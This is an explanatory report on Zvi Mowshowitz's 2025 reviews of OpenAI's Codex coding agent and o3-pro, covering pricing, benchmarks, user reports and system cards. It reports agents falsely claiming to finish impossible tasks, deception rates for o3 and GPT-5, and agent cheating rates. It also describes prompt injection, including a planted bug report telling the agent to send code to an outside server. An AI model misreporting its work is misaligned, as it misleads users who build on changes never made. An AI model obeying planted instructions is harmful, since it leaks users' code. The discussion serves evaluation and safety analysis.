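# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's Codex agent and o3-pro, May to June 2025

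## The two releases and how Mowshowitz reviewed them

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter mostly about artificial intelligence. He publishes a long numbered roundup of AI news every week and reviews releases he considers important separately. In May and June 2025 he reviewed two products from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Codex is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running tests with little human input. o3-pro is a slower and stronger version of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers).

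OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025. Mowshowitz's review, "The Codex of Ultimate Vibing", came out on 20 May, and two days later he added more user reports in his weekly roundup, *AI #117* (2025). OpenAI opened Codex to subscribers on its $20 plan on 3 June. On 10 June it released o3-pro and cut the price of ordinary o3 by 80%. Mowshowitz reviewed o3-pro on 17 June in *o3 Turns Pro* (2025).

### Mowshowitz's method

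Mowshowitz waits before reviewing a release. In *AI #120*, published the week o3-pro launched, he put off his verdict, writing "As is my custom, I'm going to wait a bit", and added that a model this slow gave him more reason than usual. He waited four days for Codex and seven for o3-pro. During the wait, he gathers the company's announcement and safety documents, scores from outside testers, and posts by users on X. He also asks his followers for reactions in a thread, sometimes with a poll. The finished review reprints many of the replies, with his comments in between, and usually advises readers which tool to use for which job.

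He had used this format before. His earlier review *o1 Turns Pro* covered o3-pro's predecessor and said that readers with hard problems in coding, mathematics or science should probably pay $200 a month for it, and that others maybe shouldn't. In the spring of 2025, after reading people's reactions, he drew up rules for choosing a model in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*: o3 for work that needs tools, Google's Gemini 2.5 for very large files, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it was clearly good enough.

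Mowshowitz said he relied on his own threads because OpenAI staff, especially its president Greg Brockman, were picking out and spreading favorable posts about Codex, most of which didn't compare it with its rivals. Asking on his own account avoids OpenAI's selection of posts. It does less to produce comparisons, since people still report on whatever they happened to try, and nobody sets them the same task. The samples can also be very small. One of his o3-pro polls, on whether the model made fewer false statements than o3, drew 19 answers and split about evenly, which is compatible with a clear majority of his readers holding either view.

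Mowshowitz's method is good at finding the range of experiences and the recurring complaints, but poor at estimating how common any of them are. He could check a fair amount about o3-pro himself, because he was sending it questions all week. His Codex review relies on other people's reports. In early June he was still writing that he was glad to have put off getting back to coding.

### How Codex handled a task at launch

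Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's 16 May announcement, *Introducing Codex* (2025), including the model's standing instructions printed at the end.

A user first connected a repository on GitHub, a website where many programmers keep a project's files and the history of every change. The user then opened Codex from the ChatGPT sidebar, typed a request, and clicked either "Code" or "Ask". The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) explained in *OpenAI Codex* on launch day that "Ask" worked from a read-only copy of the repository and started faster, while "Code" built a full environment in which the agent could run and test the program.

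Each task got its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment on remote servers, with the repository already loaded. The user could supply a setup script to download dependencies, the packages of other people's code that nearly all software needs. After setup, the agent worked offline, using the repository and whatever the script had installed.

From there the agent read and edited files and ran commands, including the project's tests and tools that check code for errors without running it. OpenAI had trained the model to keep running tests until they passed. One task in the announcement was to fix a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers, where a function gave wrong answers when a user nested one model inside another. The request was mostly the bug report, plus an instruction to fix the problem by editing and testing the code.

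OpenAI said that a task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes, and Willison put it at about 8 to 10. The user could watch the agent's progress but could not correct its course midway. OpenAI listed this, along with the lack of image input, among the limitations of what it called a research preview. When the agent finished, it committed its changes (recorded them in the project's history inside the sandbox) and returned a summary citing the changed files and the test output. The user could then ask for revisions, bring the changes onto a local machine, or open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a person reviews before it joins the main code. OpenAI told users to check all of the agent's code by hand before running or merging it.

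A project could also include instructions for the agent in text files named AGENTS.md. A programmer might use one to explain how the code is organized, which commands run the tests, or what style to follow. Under OpenAI's standing instructions, each file applies to the folder that holds it and everything below. If files conflict, a more deeply nested file takes precedence over one higher up, and a direct request from the user overrides both. If a file lists checks, the model must run them all after its last edit, even if it has changed only the documentation.

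Two users could reach different conclusions about how well Codex worked depending on whether their repositories had good tests, which let the agent find out that its first attempt had failed. OpenAI similarly wrote that the agents do best with a configured environment, reliable tests and clear documentation.

Each task had a separate sandbox, so a user could start many at once and do something else in the meantime. OpenAI recommended this asynchronous way of working and advised users to give well-scoped tasks to several agents at the same time. But because the sandboxes were isolated, two agents that started from the same copy of the code couldn't see each other's edits. If both rewrote the same function, somebody had to reconcile the two pull requests afterwards.

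At first the agent had no internet access, as a safety measure, so it couldn't do work that involved a live website and got stuck if the setup script had missed a package. Mowshowitz relayed complaints about missing packages and said that almost everything he wanted to code involved dealing with websites. On 3 June OpenAI made internet access optional. It stayed off by default, and users who turned it on could limit the agent to chosen domains.

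The risk here is prompt injection, where text that an AI reads contains instructions meant to turn it against its user. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI's documentation in which an attacker files a bug report asking the agent to run a command that sends the project's most recent changes to an outside server. If the agent complies, it leaks private code. Willison thought OpenAI's approach was sensible, but he pointed out that the preset list of permitted sites had 71 domains, any of which might offer a way to extract data.

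The user reports in the 20 and 22 May reviews all concern the offline version, and some of the complaints were out of date within two weeks.

### The names

On launch day Willison counted four OpenAI products called Codex, and his count didn't include codex-1, the model inside the cloud agent.

| Name | What it is | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (2025) | Coding agent that runs in the cloud, opened from ChatGPT | codex-1 |
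| Codex CLI | Open-source coding agent for the terminal on the user's own computer, released in April 2025 | codex-mini-latest by default from 16 May |
| codex-1 | Model trained further on software tasks | o3 |
| codex-mini-latest | Smaller, faster model for Codex CLI, also on sale to developers | o4-mini |
| Codex (2021) | Early coding model that powered the first version of GitHub Copilot | GPT-3 generation |

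Mowshowitz misidentified codex-1 in one line of his review, telling readers who preferred the command line that OpenAI was giving them "codex-1, a variant of o4-mini". According to OpenAI, codex-1 is a version of o3, and it ran the cloud agent. The terminal program got codex-mini-latest, which is derived from o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than o3. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI introduced the terminal model as "a smaller version of codex-1, a version of o4-mini", and a quick reader could think the last phrase describes codex-1. A reader who saw only Mowshowitz's line would think that Codex ran on a much weaker model than it did, but he reproduced OpenAI's correct description of codex-1 elsewhere in the review, so the error doesn't affect his judgment of the cloud agent.

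OpenAI later called the cloud agent "Codex cloud", then quietly changed the name to "Codex web" in December 2025, as Willison noticed.

### What o3-pro added

o3-pro was not a new model in the way that o3 had been. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it uses the same underlying model as o3 and thinks for longer, with the aim of giving more reliable answers. OpenAI recommended it for hard questions where being right matters more than being quick. Like o3, it could search the web, analyze files and images, run Python code, and draw on ChatGPT's memory of the user. It couldn't generate images, and it didn't work with canvas, ChatGPT's panel for editing documents and code.

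People outside OpenAI could only guess how o3-pro used its extra computation. Developers paid ten times as much for it as for o3 at the new price, which fitted a theory circulating among users that o3-pro runs o3 ten times on each question and takes a majority vote. The site Latent Space mentioned the theory, as unverified, in its introductory note to Hylak and Gauba's *God is hungry for Context*, an early review of the model.

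OpenAI described the wait for an o3-pro answer as "a few minutes", but Mowshowitz often waited fifteen minutes or more, which makes o3-pro a different kind of product. He compared using it to using Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature that spends a long time searching the web and then writes a report. With both, users send a question, do other work, and come back later. Codex users had to work this way too, and how disruptive they found the wait for either Codex or o3-pro depended on how easily they could switch between tasks.

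### Who could use them, and for how much

ChatGPT's two main individual plans cost $20 a month (Plus) and $200 a month (Pro). On Plus, OpenAI limited use of its better models. Its help pages, as quoted in the forum thread *ChatGPT Plus User Limits, valid for 2025*, listed limits of 100 messages a week with o3, 100 a day with o4-mini-high and 300 a day with o4-mini. TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus a massive boost* pointed out that subscribers couldn't see how many messages they had left. BGR reported that when the price of o3 fell in June, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that the company had doubled the o3 limits for Plus.

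Pro began as a plan for people who kept hitting such limits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* offered unlimited use of o1, the best model at the time, and access to o1 pro mode, which used more computation on the hardest problems. By May 2025 o3 had replaced o1, and Mowshowitz said o3 and Deep Research were the main reasons people had been paying for Pro before Codex.

Codex went first to Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers. OpenAI's announcement now says Business instead of Team, but Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) preserves the launch-day wording. OpenAI charged nothing extra for the first weeks. Plus subscribers got access on 3 June, with limits that SiliconANGLE (2025) described as generous for a limited time, though OpenAI might slow them down at busy periods. o3-pro replaced o1-pro for Pro and Team users on 10 June and reached Enterprise and education accounts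 a week later. Developers could buy it through OpenAI's API from the first day. The Plus plan didn't include it.

For Codex's first two and a half weeks, an individual had to be paying $200 a month to try it. Mowshowitz noted this when explaining why the early reaction was muted. The restriction also affected the replies he got, although it's hard to say in which direction. People who already pay that much for ChatGPT may be inclined to like OpenAI's products, but many also have competing tools and know what those can do.

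One user he quoted objected to the price of Pro, which costs $2,160 a year more than Plus, and doubted that it could be ten times as good. Mowshowitz answered that the ratio is the wrong comparison because a programmer's time is worth much more than either subscription. For an employee who costs a company $100,000 a year, the extra $2,160 is about 2% of that cost, so a tool that raised the person's output by 3% would pay for itself. The arithmetic is sound, and he noted that the gain must be measured against rival tools and go to whoever pays the bill. But his argument depends on the size of the gain, which neither he nor the people answering him had estimated four days after the launch.

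## What OpenAI disclosed and what the tests measured

On the day it launched Codex, OpenAI published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and known risks. Mowshowitz credited the company for publishing it, since OpenAI could have argued that a preview built on an existing model didn't need one. The card, *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), is short and covers four risks specific to the product. A user might ask for something harmful, such as malware. An attacker might take over the agent through prompt injection. The agent might write buggy or insecure code, or claim to have finished a task when it hadn't. Mowshowitz had the most to say about this last risk.

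### False claims of completion

In early testing, OpenAI gave Codex some coding tasks that were extremely hard or impossible, such as changing code that didn't exist. The agent often reported completing them. This is worse than an ordinary failure in a tool that people leave alone for up to half an hour, because the user may build on a change that the agent never made.

OpenAI trained against the habit by creating situations in which the honest answer was "I couldn't do this". It altered real coding environments and generated artificial ones. In some, the sandbox lacked a file the task needed, and in others it held a different repository from the one in the user's request. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. It penalized codex-1 for reporting results that didn't match its actions, and rewarded it for admitting to missing files, limits or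 doubts. The model correctly said it couldn't complete the task in 15% of test cases before this training and 85% afterwards.

The test contained only tasks that Codex couldn't complete, so the 15% misreporting rate doesn't apply to all its work. If one in twenty of a user's tasks is impossible and Codex misreports 15% of those, fewer than one report in a hundred is false. Someone who starts 20 tasks a day would still get about one false report a week, and it would look like all the others. The real rate could also be higher than the test suggests, because OpenAI generated the test cases artificially, with the same kinds of obstacles that it had used in training. We can infer little from the figure about tasks that go wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as a bug that the agent only half fixes.

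Mowshowitz called the training a big help but added that "85% really isn't 99%". His larger objection was to the method. He argued that a model learns to pretend because pretending earned a reward somewhere in its training, and that the habit is hard to remove afterwards. Adding tasks that reward honesty helps, but if other training tasks still reward false claims of success, the model will keep pretending, and he expected the problem to get bigger. He wanted developers to find every such task and make sure they always catch the false claim, though he admitted that this was asking a lot and wasn't sure it would be worth it.

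The addendum has too little detail to test this argument, but OpenAI published more in August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar account of the cause, saying that models may learn to trick fallible graders because success is highly rewarded. OpenAI tested o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 on coding tasks made impossible by obstacles such as missing network access. o3 gave deceptive responses in 47% of cases. For GPT-5, OpenAI again used training that rewarded the model for admitting failure, and the rate was 17%. OpenAI also used an automated monitor to check the models' reasoning in a large sample of realistic conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

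These results support part of what Mowshowitz said. Rewarding honesty on impossible tasks left a substantial part of the problem unsolved for a second time, as he would have predicted. But the problem shrank from one model to the next, whereas he had expected it to grow unless developers closed every loophole.

Agents still cheat, at rates that vary widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. In December 2026, it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

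### Prompt injection and the network

Mowshowitz wrote that keeping Codex offline while it worked "definitely does the job for now" against prompt injection. An offline agent can't read instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page, and if it picks up malicious instructions elsewhere, it can't send the user's code to anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could still plant instructions in the repository, the packages it depends on, or whatever else the user had loaded into the sandbox.

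OpenAI therefore also trained codex-1 to ignore planted instructions. It tested the model with attacks that tried to make it abandon its task or do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. The model ignored 98% of them, which is a good score against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker would be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once in 35 attempts.

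Mowshowitz slightly overstated the protection that comes from cutting off the agent's network access. The harms OpenAI listed were leaked code, deleted data, and harmful changes to the code, such as a backdoor (a hidden way in for the attacker). Without a network, the agent can't leak code or wipe a remote database, but it can still write a backdoor, which enters the project if the pull request's reviewer misses it. The defenses against this were the model's training and the reviewer's attention.

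OpenAI kept internet access off for 18 days, then made it optional on 3 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the tradeoffs were complex and people should read about the risks carefully. Users could also restrict the agent to the types of request that normally fetch information instead of sending it, and Willison thought it wise to do so. This restriction makes data theft harder, though an agent can still send data out in the address of a page it requests.

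From then on, the addendum's argument about network access applied only to users who left it off. OpenAI hasn't since declared prompt injection solved. According to OpenAI's *Elevated risk labels*, the settings screen for Codex's network access now carries an "Elevated Risk" warning because of prompt injection, and the company may remove such labels once safeguards are good enough.

### o3-pro's missing system card

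The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing whether a model reaches dangerous levels of capability. The Codex addendum ends by reporting that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided codex-1 didn't reach the framework's "High" threshold in any of the three tracked areas. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* lists these as biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and reports the same finding for o3.

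The addendum has no new test results in those areas. OpenAI argued that the extra training hadn't substantially changed what the model could do, citing scores similar to the original o3's on tests such as SWE-bench, where models fix real reported bugs. SWE-bench can't show much about biology, but there is little reason to expect coding practice to improve a model's biology skills. Mowshowitz wanted more detail but thought the finding was fine.

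OpenAI published no card or addendum for o3-pro. It referred readers to o3's card because the two share a model. A reader later quoted OpenAI's statement in the comments on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author about OpenAI's newer Pro models ("SOTA" means state of the art).

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024, objected that the document is called a *system* card because the model isn't the only thing that matters. o3's card might not describe what the model can do with far more computation per question. Brundage suspected that o3-pro was at the same Preparedness level as o3 and wasn't very worried about this launch, but did worry that careless procedures become more dangerous as models improve. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be much the same, Brundage wanted the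 company to say so.

Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI could do without a card if it explained why, and he offered three possible explanations:

- OpenAI had tested o3 with large amounts of computation for the original card, so it had in effect tested o3-pro already.
- The Preparedness team had tested o3-pro and found no important difference from o3.
- OpenAI didn't count o3-pro as a release because only people on the $200 plan could use it.

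He didn't accept the argument about the $200 plan, though he thought it would be consistent with earlier OpenAI decisions. It would also have been false, since developers could buy o3-pro too. He guessed that the Preparedness team had looked at o3-pro and seen no serious problem. He still wanted the results ("I want o3-pro on those charts"), because the original card is full of test scores and o3-pro's would presumably be different.

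OpenAI's one-line statement gave none of these explanations. It relied on the shared model and left open whether anybody had tested the extra computation. The best defense of OpenAI came from the reader who quoted the line. Anyone can send the ordinary model a question many times and ask a model to choose the best answer, the reader argued, so if the ordinary model is safe to release, it must also be safe when used this way. That is a reasonable argument for not making a new release decision, but it only works if the original tests covered such use, and it doesn't tell outsiders what the stronger version can do. Mahajan's experience suggests that the difference can be noticeable. He and his colleagues saw quite a large improvement after accidentally spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard version.

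OpenAI did publish safety results for another version of o3, the web-browsing agent o3 Operator, in its *o3 CUA system card*. OpenAI had trained both codex-1 and o3 Operator further, but not o3-pro. The company seems to have treated new training as the reason to publish new results, the distinction Brundage was disputing.

Mowshowitz had run into a related problem in December 2024. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he complained that the test results in o1's card came from a different version of the model than the one OpenAI released. He asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to o1 or o1 pro, but received no substantive reply before he published.

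OpenAI doesn't appear to have published safety results for o3-pro later. The GPT-5 card lists o3-pro as the predecessor of GPT-5's pro version but uses ordinary o3 for comparison. It does give the kind of explanation Brundage and Mowshowitz had wanted. OpenAI considered the standard version's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro version's, so it didn't repeat those tests. It made an exception for biology, because the model was near the High threshold there and extra computation could raise its scores. This reasoning supports Mowshowitz's view that the charts for o3-pro might have looked different.

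OpenAI did not publicly continue this practice. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing separate safety tests for either model.

### From a 64% preference to 100 rating points

OpenAI's main evidence that o3-pro was better than o3 was that expert reviewers preferred its answers. Altman said he hadn't believed the win rates when he first saw them. Mowshowitz worked out what a 64% win rate would mean on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question.

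Arena turns votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. If one model is D points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win, p, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solving for D gives

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A 50% win rate gives a rating lead of zero. At 64%, the ratio of wins to losses is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives a lead of 100 points. Adding these to o3's rating put o3-pro at 1509, in first place ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

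Mowshowitz called this "a very impressive statistic" that also "doesn't mean much of anything", partly because he no longer trusted Arena as an overall measure of quality. It ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, above o3. His other reason was that o3 and o3-pro are nearly the same product. When two models write in much the same way, a small difference in quality can decide most of the votes. In a comparison with Gemini, many people would vote on style or length instead, and those votes would move the result closer to 50%.

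The effect can be large. If half of the voters ignore quality and split evenly, a 64% preference becomes 57%, and the same formula gives a lead of 49 points instead of 100. So the 100 points describe how o3-pro did against o3 but poorly predict how it would do against other models. The reviewers also took part in OpenAI's own evaluation, and the Arena voters who set o3's rating might have judged the same answers differently.

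OpenAI also reported "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as passed only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. This measure suits a product sold on dependable answers, and it also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If attempts were independent, a model that was right 80% of the time would pass 41% of questions, and one that was right 90% of the time would pass 66%.

### LiveBench and Lech Mazur's tests

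Outside testers found smaller gains. Bindu Reddy, whose company Abacus.AI helps run the LiveBench benchmark, reported that o3-pro's overall score was no higher than o3's. The main reason was that o3-pro scored far below o3 in agentic coding, which tests whether a model can use tools over several steps, look at the results and try again. That the average stayed level despite this drop implies that o3-pro did better in other categories. The LiveBench result therefore doesn't contradict the reviewers, who were comparing finished answers rather than agentic work.

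Mowshowitz wondered whether OpenAI had built o3-pro to reason for longer and, to keep it from searching the web endlessly, had made it too reluctant to use its tools. Nobody outside the company could check this. Dominik Lukes, a user who had been testing the model, also felt that it used tools less readily than o3, but pointed out that o3 might just seem more active because it shows users what it is doing.

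Lech Mazur, an independent benchmark maker, ran o3-pro on four tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result for o3-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Word Connections | Sort words into hidden groups | 87.3%, against 79.5% for o3 and 82.5% for o1-pro |
| Creative Writing | Write short stories to a set of requirements | Small improvement over o3 |
| Thematic Generalization | Work out a theme from examples and find another case of it | No improvement |
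| Confabulations | Avoid inventing answers that a supplied text doesn't contain | Very little improvement |

o3-pro did substantially better than o3 on Word Connections, losing 12.7 percentage points rather than 20.5, a reduction of 38%. Extra time helps on these puzzles because a wrong grouping usually leaves words that don't fit anywhere, so the model can detect the mistake and start again.

Mowshowitz thought the Confabulations result was the most important of the four, because some users were saying that o3-pro made far fewer false statements than o3. The test measures only whether a model declines to answer when the answer isn't there. A model that is better at finding correct answers could make fewer mistakes in everyday use and still be just as likely to invent one when it finds none. Mowshowitz guessed, partly for this reason, that the improvement was modest, and he advised people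 to stay nearly as skeptical of o3-pro as they had been of o3.

### The o3 price cut

The 80% cut lowered o3's API price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and output includes the reasoning a model does before it answers. The size of the cut raised suspicion that OpenAI had swapped in a weaker model. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, ran o3 again after the cut and found no difference from its earlier results. This makes a serious loss of ability unlikely, though testing on one set of puzzles might not reveal a small change in other kinds of work.

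Take a developer who sends the model 50,000 tokens of code and documents and pays for 10,000 tokens of output.

| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, old price | $0.50 | $0.40 | $0.90 |
| o3, new price | $0.10 | $0.08 | $0.18 |
| o3-pro | $1.00 | $0.80 | $1.80 |

Mowshowitz thought that for many purposes the o3 price cut mattered more than o3-pro, which he still considered a model for special cases. He thought o3-pro was too expensive to use at scale through the API. His view of the price cut seems right for developers, because it applied to every o3 request they were already making, while o3-pro helped only with questions that were hard enough to need it and didn't need a quick answer. The API price didn't directly affect people on the $200 plan, who already had unlimited o3.

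The cut in o3's price also weakened the case for o3-pro. Running the sample task on o3-pro instead of o3 cost $0.90 more before the cut and $1.62 more after it. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, gave the example of developers choosing whether to pay ten times as much to raise an agent's success rate from 95% to 99%. If o3-pro offered that improvement on the sample task, a developer would spend $162 more per hundred tasks to prevent four failures, or $40.50 for each one. That is worth paying if a failure takes up an hour of a programmer's time, but not if an automatic test can catch the failure and the developer can run o3 again for 18 cents.

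## What users reported, and how Codex compared with Claude Code

Codex had few independent test scores, so Mowshowitz based his verdict mostly on what users posted in its first four days. The most striking post came from Flavio Adamo, who had Codex convert an old project from Python 2.7 to 3.11 and from version 1 to version 5 of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Much Python 2 code won't run under Python 3, so converting a project by hand means fixing small breakages throughout. Adamo said the job usually takes weeks and Codex took 12 minutes. When another user asked about cleanup, Adamo said a few problems with Docker, a system for packaging and running software, took a couple of minutes to fix.

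Migrations like this suit an agent well because the differences between versions are documented and the project's tests can catch many mistakes. But Adamo didn't say how big the project was or how much of it the tests covered, and a mistake in rarely used code could go unnoticed for months.

A user called 0.005 Seconds closed seven tickets (logged bugs and requests) in one day at work, and said Codex quickly handled small and medium tasks in familiar code. Another, Sunless, used it on "tech debt", the repairs and tidying that programmers put off. Mowshowitz, who quoted Sunless in *AI #117*, remarked that a tool like Codex may be most valuable right after people get access, because they can give it all the easy jobs they have been saving up. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the early reports, since the seven tickets might have come from such a backlog and users had not yet had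 time to run out of easy jobs.

Many of the complaints were about Codex's lack of internet access, which OpenAI soon added as an option. Others were about how much supervision Codex needed. Fleischman Mena, one of the more skeptical users, said it still needed close attention and carefully chosen context to give decent results. Alex Mizrahi reported that it had "fixed" a bug that didn't exist. Even a harmless change like that wastes time, because the reviewer has to work out that the original code was right.

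### Mid-sized tasks

The user sdmat called Codex a scalpel, excellent "if you know what it is you want to cut". Conrad Barski, a programmer, agreed, saying its strength was solving 99.9% of middling problems rather than half of all hard ones. sdmat replied that middling problems make up more than 90% of a hard problem, so someone who knows where to divide the work can get most of it done with Codex.

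Nobody had measured these percentages, and the argument depends heavily on the first one. Suppose a hard job divides into 20 pieces. If Codex gets each piece right 99.9% of the time, independently, it will get all 20 right 98% of the time. At 95% per piece, that falls to 36%. A user who checks each piece before starting the next can stop errors from accumulating, but has to do 20 reviews. Dividing the job well also takes a good programmer, so on this view Codex helps good programmers most.

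Every's *Vibe Check* (2025), one of the few reviews by people who had used Codex for several days, reached a similar conclusion. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media and software company, and Kieran Klaassen, one of its senior engineers, tried Codex before launch. Shipper used it to add a small interface improvement to the company's email assistant, whose code he had never worked on, and had it running for customers in under an hour. Yet Shipper, who usually codes new ideas from scratch, said he did not use Codex every day. Klaassen, who was maintaining a large existing product, said he did.

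### The comparisons with other agents

Codex had several established rivals. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for the terminal. Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and Cline is an agent that works inside an editor. Devin, like Codex, is meant to work as an autonomous software engineer. Mentat is a less well-known coding agent. Only a few of the users who praised or criticized Codex mentioned any of these rivals.

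| Who | Compared Codex with | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Bishop | Cursor and Claude Code | Would keep using Codex, but Cursor remained the main tool, with some Claude Code |
| Lemonaut | Devin, Cursor and Cline | Little advantage over combining the others; needed more hand-holding than Devin or Cline, but solved one fairly difficult request |
| Scott Swingle | Mentat | Mentat was faster and more polished, while Codex had to rerun many steps; preferred o3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the underlying model |
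| Every | Devin | Codex had no browser in which to try out what it had built |
| Riley Coyote | Claude Code and most other AI coding tools | Nothing else was in the same class |

Swingle's report is the closest to a head-to-head test. Mowshowitz didn't say whether Swingle had a stake in Mentat, but people who use a little-known product as their point of comparison often have some connection to it. If Swingle did, the complaints about speed and polish should count for less, but the praise for o3 would be more credible because it came from a competitor.

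Riley Coyote gave Codex the most lavish praise in the review, comparing it to a private team of expert developers, and claimed to have 35 to 40 unfinished projects to use it on. A commenter on the review warned readers to ignore the account, saying it had spread a story in January about a shocking secret breakthrough at OpenAI, supposedly from an insider, and was either joking or promoting the company. That accusation is unproven, but even if it is false, the report contains no result that anyone could check.

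Apart from Riley Coyote's report, the only direct evidence on how Codex compared with Claude Code comes from Diamond Bishop, who spent a weekend using them on two projects and kept using both tools afterward. Mowshowitz nevertheless concluded that Codex was "much less practically useful than rival agents". He thought the model and the asynchronous work were excellent, but that the rest of the product let them down. He thought Codex suited advanced users with a lot of work to hand out, and he expected OpenAI to fix the weaknesses fairly easily.

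People who loved Codex and people who didn't made the same complaint, so the judgment about the product is better supported than the number of comparisons suggests. 0.005 Seconds called the model incredible and the interface mediocre, and sdmat thought it was fantastic but rough around the edges. Criticism from fans is stronger evidence than more praise would be, because OpenAI's president was spreading favorable posts. But these reports don't show whether Codex was better than Claude Code specifically, and Mowshowitz's review included no test of his own that might have shown this.

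### Background and active agents

Mowshowitz endorsed the distinction that Sully, a user who often posts about AI tools, drew between background and active agents. A background agent does jobs the user doesn't want to do. Its speed and interface hardly matter, but its work must be easy to review and correct. An active agent greatly speeds up work that users want to do themselves, so its speed and interface matter a great deal.

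Codex seemed both impressive and awkward because OpenAI had built it to run in the background, but it needed too much guidance for users to leave it alone for long. If each attempt takes 10 minutes and the first needs three rounds of corrections, the user waits 40 minutes in total and has to come back and remember the task about four times. In an editor, the same corrections might take a few seconds each.

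Bishop wanted to keep the editor open and work on the code alongside the agent, and found it too cumbersome to pass everything through GitHub branches (separate copies of the code). Mowshowitz strongly agreed. He thought that designing Codex for users to close the editor meant assuming the agent's work would be right, which he called a terrible assumption. He had already stopped using Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, because it needed so much supervision that he might as well do the job himself.

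Sully and another user, Mat Ferrante, expected the two kinds of agent to start invoking each other. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #120* that by June Sully was running Claude Code and Cursor at once for different tasks, which he thought made sense for anyone able to keep track of both.

### Whether the $200 plan was worth it

ChatGPT Pro costs an extra $2,160 a year, which Mowshowitz considered trivial for a programmer. That is 1.4% of a $150,000 salary, or about 29 hours' pay in a 2,000-hour working year. To break even, Codex would have to save a little over half an hour a week, after subtracting the time spent writing requests and reviewing the results. Adamo's migration alone would make up for several years of the extra cost if it really replaced weeks of work.

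Fleischman Mena objected that the same money could buy more elsewhere. It would pay for nine other $20 subscriptions, or for o3 through the API, which a programmer could plug into half a dozen competing agents. Mena calculated that $2,160 would buy about 43 million tokens, noting that *War and Peace* is only about 750,000. At o3's price in May, it would in fact buy 43 million tokens of input and another 43 million of output.

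This is less than the comparison with a novel suggests, because an agent rereads the code and its own earlier steps as it works. Aaron Levie of Box noted that an agent can use hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens on one task. A task that takes a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output costs $12 at the May price, ignoring any discount for repeated input. The $2,160 would pay for 180 such tasks a year, or between three and four a week, and 0.005 Seconds closed twice that many tickets in a day. A heavy user was therefore better off with the subscription, at least while OpenAI charged nothing extra for Codex.

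Mena's argument became much stronger in June. After the o3 price cut, the same task cost $2.40, so the extra $2,160 for Pro would pay for 900 such tasks. By then Codex was also available on the $20 plan, so the extra money bought only higher limits and the rest of the Pro package, no longer access to Codex itself. Mowshowitz's own test was the gain over rival options, which by mid-June included the cheaper plan.

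### Waiting for o3-pro

o3-pro was part of that package, and most of the disagreement about it came down to patience. McKay Wrigley, whom Mowshowitz calls an eternal optimist, posted the times for four requests, which ranged from 19 to 26 minutes. Wrigley was delighted with the model but wouldn't use it every day, and suggested escalating a problem to o3-pro when another model was stuck. Two less happy users waited 13 minutes each, one for an answer to a trivial question about a post on Twitter and the other for a mediocre edit of an essay.

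Mowshowitz once answered a text message 20 minutes late because he was waiting for o3-pro to answer the question in it. Sometimes he waited 15 minutes and got an error. He usually also put the same question to o3 and Claude Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. He thought o3-pro's answers were definitely better than o3's, and he loved how concise they were. In one of his reader polls, almost half of the people with access to o3-pro said they rarely used it for a given question, and only about a quarter said they usually did, though they could ask another question at no extra charge. In a second poll, o3-pro came out only slightly ahead of o3.

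Mowshowitz thought most people didn't need o3-pro, and he advised those who wanted one expensive subscription to choose Claude Max, Anthropic's equivalent of ChatGPT Pro. He suggested that people with access to everything use Opus and o3-pro by default and Claude Sonnet for quick questions. For coding, he would try o3-pro only after Opus, Gemini and perhaps o3 had failed, because he didn't want to have to remind himself every 15 minutes what he was doing.

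o3-pro also changed while people were judging it, so two accurate reports from the same week could disagree about whether it could read a long contract. John Hughes, who was interested in legal work, was thrilled to find that it accepted about 150,000 tokens, three times as many as o3 did in ChatGPT. A day later it was rejecting the same requests as too long, and Hughes now considered it much less useful to lawyers than o1-pro had been.

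### Whether o3-pro made fewer false statements

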